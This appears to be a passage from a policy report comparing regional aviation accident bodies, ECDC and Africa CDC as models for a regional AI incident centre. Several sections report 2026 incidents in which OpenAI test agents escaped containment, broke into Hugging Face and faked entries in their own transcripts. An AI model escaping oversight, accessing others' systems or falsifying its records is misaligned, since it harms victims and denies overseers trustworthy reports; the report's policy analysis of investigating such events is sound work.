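The Australian case matters most for countries without a frontier developer. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

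Fischer and Presta mainly object that companies decide for themselves what to report, when and how. No US federal law clearly requires them to report breakouts. New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours in 2027, but they will use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and no breakout so far has clearly met it. Prosecutors face a similar gap because the federal law against hacking requires proof that someone intended to gain unauthorised access.

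Estimates of the number of incidents vary widely. In July, OpenAI wrote of "a small number of cases" beyond the main breach. On 16 September it announced a system for tracking and disclosing such behaviour and published six reports. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, while Dempsey cites a count in the tens of thousands.

These figures could all be accurate, because they probably count different things. The Hugging Face breach is one incident if victims are counted, but about 700 if the agents that took part are counted. Hugging Face's own record of the attack lists more than 17,000 events. Together, the breach and the cases above affected roughly ten organisations. A regional centre would have to choose what to count before publishing any totals. Otherwise, a company that logged every attempt would look far more dangerous than one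 that logged only successful break-ins.

### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published the most detailed proposals for fixing these rules. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them or that other developers learn from them. The public has learned of recent cases mainly from outside researchers, government testers, victims and the AI companies' own announcements. Even the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

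GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the Hugging Face case helps explain each of them:

1. *Include near misses.* OpenAI's alert on 27 June would probably have qualified, two weeks before the breach.
2. *Cover training, testing and internal use.* This would close the gap that kept the July incident outside California's law.
3. *Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.* METR got in only because OpenAI invited it.
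4. *Make agents easier to trace.* Hugging Face could see that AI agents were attacking it but did not know whose they were.
5. *Specify which data developers must keep.* METR found that agents had faked some entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. It thought tampering with the message record unlikely but couldn't rule it out.
6. *Try out "safe harbours".* These would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and candidly.
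7. *Follow up.* Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and the whole industry would learn the lessons.

The second and fifth proposals look easiest to adopt, since they mostly require clearer definitions and better record-keeping. Near misses are harder because, if there really are tens of thousands of them, a small office could spend all its time sorting reports. It could ask for immediate notice only when an agent gets out of its test environment or reaches someone else's system, and accept a monthly summary of the rest.

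Safe harbours also have a weakness in the United States. California could promise not to punish a company for what it reports, but that wouldn't stop Alabama from issuing a subpoena. Reporting would still be risky unless the protection applied everywhere the company might face a case. But if the promise were too generous, a careless company could escape punishment by reporting first.

### Singapore's proposed reporting pilot

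On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that countries begin sharing incident reports without waiting for new laws. He was speaking at an online leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted as a follow-up to their September call for control of frontier AI. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that 22 countries and the European Commission took part.

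Interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share. They would then explore ways to collect and exchange it securely. The pilot would show what works and what is difficult in practice before anyone considers a wider system.

Wong wants participants in the pilot programme to learn from near misses, as the aviation industry does. Most of what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes from the developers, but businesses and public bodies that use the models also run into serious failures. Many of those failures cause no harm, so nobody has to report them. Under the proposal, a hospital that caught a dangerous answer in time could warn hospitals in other countries.

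This is useful for a region with no frontier developer, because its members could contribute what their own users see. A common form would also help to match related cases, such as one country's report of an attack by unidentified agents and another's report of agents missing from a test. But governments would need to exchange technical details quickly, so a quarterly table of totals would not be enough.

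Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead particular pieces of work and build on existing efforts. The natural candidates are the countries that signed the September call, such as Kenya and South Africa. If the United States stayed out, the pilot would depend on information from users and victims, and on whatever American companies chose to share.

The plan was still only a suggestion that countries could take up when Wong presented it, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). Wong did not name a host, budget or start date in the remarks AsiaOne reports. It is unclear whether any country had joined by early December.

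### What a regional investigator would have needed

If the agents had broken into a company in Nairobi or Jakarta, a regional centre trying to find out why would have needed six things. It could have arranged some of them even with no frontier developer in the region.

| Need | What happened in the 2026 cases | Could the region get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | OpenAI told the EU about Hugging Face, but Australia waited a month to hear about its own breach | From local victims, yes; from developers, only through contracts, voluntary agreements or laws they accept |
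| Preserved records | Hugging Face had detailed logs; OpenAI kept most of the agents' transcripts | The victim's logs, yes; the developer's, only with its consent or help from its home country |
| Access to the model | Researchers could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model | Public and open models only |
| Technical staff | Three outside specialists spent six days at OpenAI | Yes, if members pool specialists |
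| Protection for confidential evidence | OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report | Yes, through the centre's founding agreement and national laws |
| Standing in the developer's home country | State attorneys general could issue subpoenas | Not without that country's agreement |

Incident notification is the easiest thing to improve. A centre could publish one emergency address for all its members, monitor it every day and give it to the main AI companies. Companies still wouldn't have to report incidents, but they could no longer claim that they didn't know whom to tell. Reporting terms in government contracts would also help, but they wouldn't cover an agent that arrived from a test in a distant country.

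A centre could learn a lot from the victim's records alone. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its logs and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the days it would have expected. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. METR met similar blocks until OpenAI lifted them. A regional centre should therefore have an open model installed and tested before it needs one.

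Investigations can be expensive, however. METR used $400,000 of computing in a six-day investigation, which would be 4 percent of a $10 million annual budget. Most incidents will be much smaller, but a centre that relied on the developer for free computing would be asking a favour of the company it was investigating.

Confidentiality would be partly within the region's control. Members could make it an offence to leak evidence, exempt incident files from public-records requests and let the centre publish its conclusions without the developer's permission. They could let a company request the removal of trade secrets but give someone else the final decision. An independent referee might have allowed more direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in METR's report. OpenAI limited the report to thirty, though the researchers had given the company a private version with more than a hundred.

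None of this would give an investigator access to OpenAI's offices. By investigating at the victim company, the centre could establish how the agents got in, what they took and whether its defences had failed. To find out what instructions the agents had received, or why OpenAI's staff had let a test continue, the centre would need OpenAI's cooperation or an agreement with the United States, similar to the rules that give foreign investigators a formal role after an air accident.

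## Regional air accident investigation agencies

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944 sets out who investigates when an aircraft crashes abroad and which other countries may join. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. A country that can't investigate a crash itself may delegate the work to another country or to a regional body. Seven West African countries share one such body, and a group of former Soviet states shares another.

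### Who leads and who may take part

The current edition of ICAO's Annex 13, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), makes preventing accidents the sole aim of an investigation. Investigators do not assign blame or liability, and their work must stay separate from any court case. Every country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator.

The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, can each appoint a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies involved. Suppose an airliner designed and built in the United States, registered in Ireland and leased to a Ghanaian airline crashes in Liberia. Liberia would lead, and Ireland, Ghana and the United States could each send a representative. The American representative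 could bring engineers from the manufacturer.

These representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. In return, they must hand over any relevant information they have and keep the investigation's progress confidential. If Liberia specifically asked the United States to take part, the United States would have to appoint someone. A country whose citizens died has a smaller role and can send an expert to visit the scene, follow progress and receive the final report.

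Investigators must have access to all the evidence without delay. The country leading the investigation must normally keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings, so that people will speak openly next time. However, a designated national authority can release these records if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
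| Notify the other countries involved | As quickly as possible |
| Send them a preliminary report | 30 days after the accident |
| Comment on the draft final report | 30 days, or 60 on request |
| Publish the final report | 12 months, "if possible" |
| Reply to a safety recommendation | 90 days |

If the final report is late, the lead country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Safety recommendations are not binding, but a country that receives one must say what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing.

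### What a regional body can take on

ICAO's audits found that many countries had too little money and too few qualified people to investigate accidents properly. ICAO's *Manual on Regional Accident and Incident Investigation Organization* (2011) suggests that a shared body may be the only realistic option for some of them.

The manual describes a basic and a fuller version of the regional body. In the basic version, national authorities still run the investigations, while the regional body writes common rules, checks that members follow them and gives advice. In the fuller version, members delegate all or part of an investigation to a regional team. A country that delegates the whole investigation also hands over the writing of the final report. But it still has to protect the site and the evidence until the team arrives, and it remains responsible for meeting its treaty obligations.

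Members can lend their own investigators or let the body hire staff directly. ICAO recommends five years of aviation experience for investigators and ten for the chief investigator. The body can ask other countries for help with rare skills, such as reading damaged flight recorders, so it doesn't need to employ every kind of specialist.

Most of the money should come from members, and the amounts can reflect the size of each country's aviation industry. Donors, banks and even manufacturers may contribute, but ICAO warns against taking money from anyone the body might have to investigate. Large investigations need separate planning, since searching for an aircraft lost at sea could cost more than a small body's annual budget. At least one country has bought insurance against such costs.

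A weak point in ICAO's model agreement is the board that reviews draft reports before they go to the country where the accident happened. Each member state has a seat on it. Board members aren't supposed to take instructions from their governments, but the governments nominate them. People who owed their seats to member governments would therefore review drafts that embarrassed those governments' transport ministries.

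### West Africa's shared agency

The members of the Banjul Accord Group Accident Investigation Agency (BAGAIA) are Cabo Verde, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Their ministers signed its founding agreement in June 2009. Basic questions were still unsettled eight years later, when its commissioner, Frostell (2017), asked in *Banjul Accord Group Accident Investigation Agency (BAGAIA)* how a country would pass its investigators' legal rights to the agency's team and what members' annual contributions would cover.

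The agency's best-documented case came that July, when a Ukrainian-registered Antonov crashed during take-off in São Tomé and Príncipe. The country was not a BAGAIA member and lacked the resources to investigate. BAGAIA's *Report of the Accident involving CAVOK Airlines CVK 7087 AN-74TK-100 Aircraft* (2021) records that the country delegated the entire investigation to the agency.

BAGAIA then passed the case to Nigeria's national bureau, AIB Nigeria, which sent experienced investigators. The bureau said this was its first investigation for another country or a regional body. Ukraine took part because the airline was based there, and São Tomé's aviation regulator worked alongside the team.

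The investigators found that the crew had tried to abort the takeoff because of birds on the runway, after passing the speed at which the airline's procedures required them to continue. Aviationline's *BAGAIA Commissioner Outlines Critical Lessons from CAVOK Airline Crash* reports that the investigators sent six safety recommendations to São Tomé's regulator, two to the airline and one to Ukraine's aviation authority. Translation, scheduling conflicts and limited time at the site slowed the work. Those involved disagreed about whether the aircraft had hit a bird. Charles Erhueh, the agency's commissioner from 2019 to 2025, said its neutrality had made the result credible.

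The case shows that a small country can get a full investigation without its own team. It also shows how much the agency depended on Nigeria.

Nigeria set up its bureau in 2006, three years before the BAGAIA agreement, and has kept it. The bureau now has a training school, a materials laboratory and a mobile office for crash sites. *RAIO Experience and Feedback* (Erhueh, 2024) reports that by May 2024 Nigeria had issued 154 of the region's 161 safety recommendations and Cabo Verde the other seven. An October 2025 total of more than 340 is hard to reconcile with these figures and may count different things.

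The smaller members benefit from having Nigeria's investigators nearby, but they can also ask Nigeria for help directly. *Aviation Safety* (Ghana News Agency, 2025) reports that the head of Nigeria's bureau described its support for Liberia and Ghana as successful collaborations. The regional agency adds common rules, a channel for requests and a more neutral name on the report. Nigeria has less to gain from paying for an agency that often relies on Nigerian staff.

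Much of BAGAIA's work has been helping members set up their own bureaus. Only Nigeria and Cabo Verde had working bureaus in 2019, but five of the seven members had them by 2025. The agency has trained more than 450 investigators, though Erhueh acknowledged they still needed practical experience. It also helped Sierra Leone prepare for an ICAO audit, and the country's score for accident investigation rose from 11 to 41 percent. These figures come from the agency's head, and Sierra Leone had just created a new bureau, which would have raised its score anyway.

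The agency has thus made its members less dependent on it for investigations. The Brookings paper predicted that an African AI task force would develop in the same way, by helping countries build national units and then connecting them. BAGAIA's experience suggests that such a body may have trouble collecting money even while countries still need it.

Members have been slow to pay their contributions for years. ThisDay (2021) reported in July that some still owed that year's. Four years later, according to Omoh's *BAGAIA Seeks Greater Support, Funding from BAG States*, Erhueh was still asking for prompt payment and said that a European Union project had made all the agency's recent workshops, training and technical support possible. Many members did not respond to invitations to work together, and the agency couldn't afford to publish its fourth newsletter.

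Accidents are also rare. In *Accident Investigation, regional aviation safety cooperation*, Omoh cites Erhueh's statement that the region had gone six years without losing an aircraft. This gives finance ministries little reason to fund a regional agency and new investigators little chance to practise. A regional AI centre, by contrast, would probably have more incidents than it could examine.

Despite the missed payments, Equatorial Guinea wrote to BAGAIA in 2025 to say that it wanted to join.

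### Certifying aircraft and investigating crashes

The Interstate Aviation Committee, based in Moscow, both investigated crashes and certified aircraft designs as safe to fly. Most countries keep these two jobs separate. Former Soviet republics set up the committee in 1991, and ICAO's manual lists twelve members as of 2011, including Armenia and Uzbekistan.

This creates a conflict of interest. If a crash exposes a flaw in a design that the committee approved, honest investigators have to criticise the committee's own work, and blaming the pilots is easier. Even if the investigators resist that temptation, airlines and bereaved families cannot be sure that they did.

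A dispute over the investigation of a Boeing 737 crash in Kazan in 2013 showed how the committee's roles as certifier and investigator could interfere with each other. Russia's aviation regulator, Rosaviatsia, disagreed with the committee about the investigation. In November 2015, before the final report was out, the committee used its power as certifier in that dispute by suspending the 737's certificate in Russia. Rosaviatsia let airlines keep flying the aircraft.

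The committee lost its certification role after the clash, and Rosaviatsia took over the work. Two years later, the committee accused the regulator of "incompetence" in certification, FlightGlobal reported.

The 2010 Smolensk crash raised a different doubt about the committee's independence. A Polish air force Tupolev crashed in fog near a Russian military airfield, killing President Lech Kaczyński and the other 95 people on board. Annex 13 doesn't cover military flights, but Russia and Poland agreed to follow it, and the committee carried out the technical investigation. In its report, published in January 2011, the committee blamed the crew for descending too low instead of diverting, and said that the presence of senior officials had put pressure on the crew.

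Poland objected that the report contained too little about the Russian air traffic controllers and the state of the airfield. The main worry was nationality rather than certification, because a body based in Moscow was judging Russian officials. Russia also kept the wreckage for years despite Poland's requests to return it, which increased suspicion in Poland that Russia was hiding something.

A Polish government commission agreed with the committee on the main cause, reporting in July 2011 that the crew had descended too low and too fast. It differed mostly by giving more weight to the controllers' mistakes and the airfield's poor equipment. A later Polish inquiry alleged an explosion, but a new government disbanded it in 2023 and rejected its work. The committee therefore seems to have been right about how the aircraft crashed, but less convincing about who else contributed.

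Combining certification and investigation also has practical advantages. People who certify aircraft understand the designs, and few small countries can afford two sets of specialists. A body with both powers can ground an unsafe aircraft at once, while one that only investigates can only recommend it. Guzzetti, writing about the United States and other countries, calls it a "false premise" that regulators and investigators have an unacceptable conflict of interest when they work together. That argument supports cooperation between separate agencies, in which investigators can use a certifier's engineers without letting the certifier decide the report's conclusions.

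An AI centre would have the same conflict if it tested a medical chatbot, told ministries the chatbot was safe and later had to investigate why it had harmed a patient. The investigators would need to ask whether the centre's own test had been too easy. The centre could delegate such investigations to a national institute or another region's centre, as São Tomé did after its crash.

### Why Europe kept national investigators

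The European Union separates aircraft certification from accident investigation. The EU Aviation Safety Agency certifies aircraft for the whole bloc, while member states investigate accidents. A 2010 EU law requires each member state to have a permanent, independent investigation authority and links these authorities through the European Network of Civil Aviation Safety Investigation Authorities. The network organises training, peer reviews and the sharing of good practice. It doesn't run investigations, although one national authority can delegate a case to another.

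Investigators have to work with local police, prosecutors and rescue services from the first hours after an accident, which is one reason to keep them national. In a presentation on the European network, Ferrante acknowledged that a regional body could share costs and experience but warned that it might disrupt this coordination. Keeping investigators national was also workable in the EU because countries such as France and Germany already had strong investigators, and smaller members could ask them for help. In West Africa in 2019, five of BAGAIA's seven members had no working bureau that could join such a network.

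Some AI incidents need local investigators more than others do. A team in another country can read a company's logs as easily as a local team can. But if a hospital's AI system has given patients the wrong doses, someone will have to interview the nurses, secure the computers and talk to the police.

### What AI lacks

Several proposals for handling AI incidents, including Singapore's reporting pilot, borrow from aviation. The comparison is useful, but aviation investigators can rely on physical wreckage and flight recorders, for which AI has only partial substitutes. They also have a treaty and a formal role for the manufacturer's country, and AI has no equivalent of either.

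The country that leads an air accident investigation controls the wreckage because the aircraft crashed in its territory. After an AI incident, the victim's computers may be in Nairobi while the model and most of the records are in California. The Smolensk crash showed how much an investigation depends on who holds the evidence, and in AI that will usually be the developer. However, investigators can copy digital evidence exactly and rerun the same version of a model, whereas they cannot repeat a crash with the same aircraft.

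A regional agreement could require organisations in member countries to preserve their systems and records after an incident. It would also have to define where an AI incident happens. The simplest rule would be that it happens in the country where the victim is, with one country leading the investigation if an attack crosses borders.

International rules require aircraft to carry flight recorders, and investigators know roughly what they will find on them. AI logs differ between companies and may also be less trustworthy, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked entries in some of their transcripts. A useful AI recorder would have to store its data where the agent couldn't alter it.

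Members could require hospitals, banks and ministries to keep such records for any AI agent they use, including the model version, the instructions, the outputs and every command the agent issued. Annex 13 advises countries without the right laboratory to have their flight recorders read elsewhere, and a regional centre could similarly read AI logs for its members.

Annex 13 works partly because countries need the same help from one another. The United States shares evidence about American aircraft with countries like Liberia, and it wants the same cooperation when an American airliner crashes overseas. Few countries have an AI developer whose records the United States might need, so it has less reason to share evidence about AI incidents. A regional treaty could require its members to share evidence, protect witnesses and answer recommendations within 90 days, but it would place no obligations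 on the United States.

In aviation, the manufacturer's country has a right to take part in an investigation and a duty to share what it knows. A region could offer that right but would have no power to impose the duty. It could invite the United States to send a representative, with advisers from the developer, and let both comment on the draft report. If the government declined, the centre could invite the company directly, as Annex 13 recommends when a manufacturer's country doesn't take part. The developer might accept so that it could correct mistakes before publication. If it refused, the centre would have to publish what it could learn from the victim.

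An AI centre could use two smaller aviation rules without help from developers. The first applies when a country neither investigates a serious event nor delegates the investigation. Another country involved can then ask to take over, and if it gets no reply within 30 days, it should proceed with the information it has. Members could give the centre the same right, so that a ministry couldn't block an investigation by failing to reply.

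The second would help sort near misses, which could number in the tens of thousands for AI. Annex 13 defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, differing from an accident "only in the result". Investigators identify one by asking whether the event could credibly have become an accident and how many defences were left to stop it. If an AI agent tried to open a blocked website and several other barriers remained, the centre could just log the attempt. If an agent had already reached the open internet from a closed test, as one of OpenAI's did in May 2026, few defences would remain, and the centre should investigate even if nobody had been harmed.

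## Disease control centres in Europe and Africa

Europe and Africa each have a shared disease agency that has to advise governments while an outbreak is spreading, often before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), in Stockholm, assesses risks and leaves the decisions to governments. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), in Addis Ababa, can also declare a continental emergency.

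### An adviser without powers

The EU founded ECDC in 2004 to "identify, assess and communicate" threats from infectious diseases. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 851/2004* (2004), the agency has no regulatory powers, so it can't close a border or fine a government. It handles *risk assessment*, or judging how dangerous a threat is. *Risk management*, or deciding what to do about it, belongs to national governments, the European Commission and the Health Security Committee, where member states coordinate.

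ECDC has some independence. It can issue a scientific opinion without a request, and it must publish its opinions. It can speak to the public on its own initiative if it tells the member states and the Commission first. When an illness of unknown origin could spread in the EU, ECDC acts on its own initiative until someone finds the source. But governments hold most of the seats on its management board, which has one member per country, three from the Commission and two chosen by the European Parliament.

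ECDC has a budget of €110.2 million for 2026, of which €92 million comes from the EU's common budget, according to its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026). The total is about 24 cents for each person in the 30 countries ECDC serves, which are the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The budget allows for 225 temporary posts, 147 contract staff and five experts on loan from governments.

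### From an alert to a risk assessment

Each country names a coordinator and "national focal points", specialists who deal with ECDC on particular diseases or tasks. They send it routine data in agreed formats. The 2022 version of the European Parliament and Council's regulation also requires countries to report serious cross-border threats as soon as they detect them, through a shared alert system. A rapid risk assessment then goes roughly like this:

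1. *Alert.* A country reports a threat, or ECDC's own staff spot signs of one.
2. *Check.* Staff compare the alert with existing data and consult national experts and, where useful, the World Health Organization.
3. *Assess.* They estimate how likely people are to catch the disease, how much harm it could do, who is most vulnerable and whether hospitals could cope.
4. *Offer options.* They list measures that governments could take, with the evidence on how well each works.
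5. *Decide.* Governments discuss the options in the Health Security Committee, and each chooses its own response.

ECDC repeats the assessment as evidence comes in. In the first three months of 2020 it published an update almost every ten days.

### What auditors found after COVID-19

The European Court of Auditors examined ECDC's work in the pandemic and interviewed officials from eight national health agencies. Its report, *The EU’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), concluded that ECDC had generally responded well with the powers it had, but had underestimated the danger in the first weeks.

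| Date in 2020 | ECDC's assessment | Events in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Low likelihood of the virus reaching the EU | No known cases |
| 14 February | Risk to the population "currently low" | First cases confirmed three weeks earlier |
| Start of March | Risk low to moderate | Virus spreading locally in northern Italy since at least 21 February |
| 12 March | "Immediate targeted action" needed | Italy had locked down three days earlier |

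ECDC had moved its emergency plan to the highest level on 31 January, two weeks before it issued an assessment telling governments that the risk was low. The plan governed the agency's staffing and the assessment described the danger to the public, so the two could reasonably differ. But a minister who read only the assessment would not have known how seriously the agency was preparing. Most national disease centres, including the American one, also underestimated the virus at first.

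Poor data made later assessments less useful. Some countries counted any death in which COVID-19 might have played a part, while others required a positive test. Many national computer systems couldn't send data to ECDC automatically, and some countries greatly under-reported infections and deaths. From October 2020 ECDC published weekly colour-coded maps of infection rates, but countries tested so differently that it had to add several disclaimers. Most governments didn't use the maps to make decisions. In *The EU’s initial contribution to the public health response to COVID-19*, the auditors had already reported problems with the timeliness and completeness of national data.

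ECDC's guidance on face masks and contact tracing came late, in April and May 2020, after several countries had written their own. Some officials also found the guidance too vague to act on. Countries with little scientific capacity valued it most. The agency could send experts to only a few places, and other governments told the auditors they had wanted similar help.

Governments could also ignore advice they disliked. In July 2020 and March 2021, ECDC said that it did not consider travel restrictions an efficient way to reduce transmission within Europe's border-free area, but most member states kept restrictions.

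ECDC's internal organisation caused some of the delays. Eleven people held the post of emergency manager between January 2020 and June 2022, and in practice they often needed a management team's approval for routine decisions. The agency had no list of work it could drop in a crisis, and it postponed or cancelled about 35 percent of the tasks it had planned for 2020.

### The 2022 reform

The EU responded by expanding ECDC's duties but gave it no power over governments. The agency can now issue formal, non-binding recommendations. It assesses each country's emergency plans every three years, coordinates a network of reference laboratories and runs a task force that can send experts to an outbreak. It also received 73 more staff posts.

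Countries must now send data according to agreed definitions and deadlines, and tell ECDC when they will be late. In July 2023, when the European Parliament reviewed the lessons of the pandemic, it still wanted a stronger duty to supply comparable data. The Commission also created its own health emergency department, whose work partly overlaps with ECDC's. Many of those the auditors consulted worried that countries would get two requests for the same information.

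According to ECDC's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the agency assessed 12 countries' preparedness in 2025, its highest number in a year, and its task force answered ten requests for help. The agency did not have to activate its emergency plan that year. The reform has therefore produced more assessments and more help in the field, but nothing on the scale of COVID-19 has tested it.

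### Africa CDC's headquarters and regional centres

African governments began discussing a shared disease agency in 2013, and the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 sped up the work. Africa CDC opened in January 2017 as part of the African Union. Its headquarters works through five regional centres, one each for central, eastern, northern, southern and western Africa, according to *Africa CDC* (Michaud and Isbell, 2023), a brief for the American health research organisation KFF. These centres help national institutes track disease and respond to outbreaks. Some became fully operational only in 2021, and their quality varies widely.

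The AU controlled Africa CDC's hiring, travel and public statements, which slowed its response to emergencies. In July 2022 the AU's executive council approved a new statute that made the agency autonomous. African leaders appointed Jean Kaseya as its first director-general in February 2023, and officials were still meeting in Nairobi that July to put the new arrangements into effect, according to Devex's *Africa CDC takes another step toward greater autonomy*.

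The new statute also let Africa CDC declare a "public health emergency of continental security". WHO's regional office for Africa objected that this power would overlap with WHO's own role, according to Devex's *African Union passed statute giving Africa CDC more independence*. The agency is independent of the AU's bureaucracy but not of governments, because health ministers hold ten of the 15 seats on its board.

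### The mpox emergency

Africa CDC first used this power on 13 August 2024, when mpox was spreading from the Democratic Republic of Congo to its neighbours. According to Think Global Health, Kaseya made the declaration after consulting health experts and African leaders, and hoped it would help Africa avoid a repeat of COVID-19, when rich countries put their own vaccine supplies first. WHO declared a global emergency the next day. The two bodies then launched a joint response plan, despite their overlapping powers.

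WHO and Africa CDC disagreed about when to end their mpox emergencies. WHO ended its emergency in September 2025, but Africa CDC extended its own after its expert committee met, according to CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*. Africa CDC lifted it on 22 January 2026. By then, countries had deployed more than five million vaccine doses, and confirmed cases had fallen by 60 percent between early and late 2025, according to Telegraph.ng's *Africa no longer facing Mpox emergency*.

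These figures come from Africa CDC and can't be used to measure how much its declaration helped, because WHO's declaration, the vaccines and the work of national health services all came in the same period. Declaring an emergency one day before WHO can't have made much difference to the disease. The agency showed its independence more clearly by making its own judgement about Africa and keeping its emergency in place for months after WHO had ended the global one.

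### Who pays for Africa CDC

Outside donors have provided most of Africa CDC's money. Michaud and Isbell found that the African Union gave the agency very little direct funding apart from some salaries. China helped pay for the headquarters, and the World Bank announced $100 million in 2022. The largest gift was $1.5 billion from the Mastercard Foundation in 2021, much of it to buy and deliver COVID-19 vaccines. The agency published no detailed budget, so outsiders could not calculate the donors' exact share.

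In January 2025 the United States froze most foreign aid, and later closed its aid agency, USAID. The direct loss to Africa CDC may have been modest, since American support in kind had been worth about $1 million to $3 million a year. But Africa CDC relies on national laboratories and epidemiologists, and in 2018 the United States had announced $150 million for African health institutes. Cuts to those institutes would leave Africa CDC with less data and fewer people to call on.

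Africa CDC held $52.9 million in cash at the end of 2025, according to a letter described in Cullinan's *Africa CDC Head Pushes For Reappointment Amid Allegations Of Intimidation* (2026). In June 2026, Africa CDC (2026) reported that the Pandemic Fund, an international fund hosted by the World Bank, would provide more than four times that amount to respond to one Ebola outbreak. The outbreak had killed close to 6,000 people by December, according to Africa Confidential's *Kaseya's second term at the CDC hangs in the balance* (2026).

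African governments promised new money for health at a conference in November 2026 and agreed to report on whether they had delivered it. The same month, Africa CDC faced adverse audit findings, and its director-general, Jean Kaseya, who is seeking a second term, faced unproven allegations of intimidation and extravagant spending. Whatever comes of the findings and allegations, an agency freed from its parent body's control over hiring and travel needs strong checks of its own.

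### Should the adviser also decide?

The main argument for separating advice from decisions is that it lets scientists describe a danger without softening it to suit a policy. Deciding whether to close schools means weighing jobs, education and public consent as well as infection rates, and voters can remove a government that weighs these badly. Governments are also more willing to join a shared advisory body when they keep the final say. An adviser that stays out of policy may avoid some political fights. Michaud and Isbell warn that Africa CDC could face the kind of controversy that its American counterpart has faced over contraception and gun violence.

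The separation has drawbacks. Governments can ignore the advice, as most did on travel, or respond in 27 different ways. An adviser may also offer a list of options because it doesn't have to choose one. In an emergency, people can die while a question passes between scientists and ministers.

ECDC's first mistake was to believe, in mid-February 2020, that the risk was low. The power to issue orders would not have fixed this, because ECDC would have based its orders on the same belief. Better data and faster revision of its risk assessment would have helped more. The power to issue orders might have helped later, when the evidence was stronger and governments' responses diverged.

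Advice can also lead to quick action when the adviser and the decision-maker are separate bodies. The EU's medicines agency only recommends whether to approve a vaccine, and the Commission decides. During the pandemic, the Commission acted on each recommendation within days, sometimes on the same day. The Commission had one question to answer and was clearly responsible for answering it, while ECDC sent many options to many governments. For a shared adviser, having a named official in each country who must reply is probably more important than having the power to give orders.

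### The global advice on AI

Governments already have two international sources of scientific advice on AI. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned to review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to reduce them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions.

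The UN General Assembly created the other source, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and the UN panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so both stay further from decisions than ECDC does. This helps governments that disagree about regulation accept a common account of the evidence. A common account also saves a region from paying its own experts to review the same research.

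The UN panel has described dangerous medical mistranslations, but a health minister in Zambia needs to know which translation app Zambian clinics use, how often it fails there and whether to renew the contract. A global review can't answer those questions, and an annual report may come too late, after the app has been updated several times.

### What a regional adviser could add

A regional advisory centre could contribute most by providing data on how AI systems perform where people use them. Each government could name a contact point, as EU countries do for ECDC. The governments would first need to agree on what to count. Otherwise, their totals would be as hard to compare as European countries' COVID-19 death counts.

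Regional centres wouldn't need reports from every hospital. The auditors noted that "sentinel surveillance", regular reporting by a small group of health professionals, can show trends more reliably than a count of all confirmed cases. For AI, 20 clinics in each country could report every week how often they used a translation app and how many dangerous errors they found. If one country's clinics found three dangerous errors in 6,000 translations and another's found 12 in the same number, the rates would be 0.5 and 2 per 1,000. The difference might come from the language, staff training or more careful checking by one group, and the adviser could send someone to find out.

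When a ministry buys a chatbot or a parliament writes an AI law, the adviser could also draft two or three versions of a clause on testing or record-keeping and explain the cost of each and the evidence for it. Small governments would probably benefit most, as they did from ECDC's guidance, but a contract clause would help only if it arrived before the ministry signed. The adviser should leave the choice of supplier to the ministry, so that the adviser can criticise the product freely later.

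In an emergency, the adviser should be able to issue a warning without waiting for a government to ask. ECDC's rule for illnesses of unknown origin would suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which knew that AI agents had broken in but didn't know whose they were. A first warning could state what the victim saw, which systems others should check, how confident the adviser is and when it will publish an update.

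A regional centre should also distinguish evidence of safety from a lack of evidence of danger. ECDC's first reassurance about COVID-19 relied partly on there being no indication that the virus spread between people. A region with few people monitoring AI systems could easily make the same mistake, because a lack of reports might only mean that nobody had looked.

Members could also let the adviser declare a regional AI emergency, as Africa CDC can for disease. A declaration might help bring in specialists from other countries, but it would risk conflict with national cybersecurity agencies, much as Africa CDC's power worried WHO. Members would need to agree beforehand who warns the public and who leads the response. An expert group could publish its advice alongside the director's decision, so everyone could see whether the director had followed it.

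## How a regional centre could divide its work

A regional centre could leave some of the three jobs to others, or do them in different places. Most existing shared bodies handle only one or two, and leave part of the work to national officials.

### The nine cases compared

For the older bodies, "testing" in this table means the nearest equivalent, such as assessing a medicine or measuring uranium.

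| Case | Design | Jobs | Legal power | Money | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
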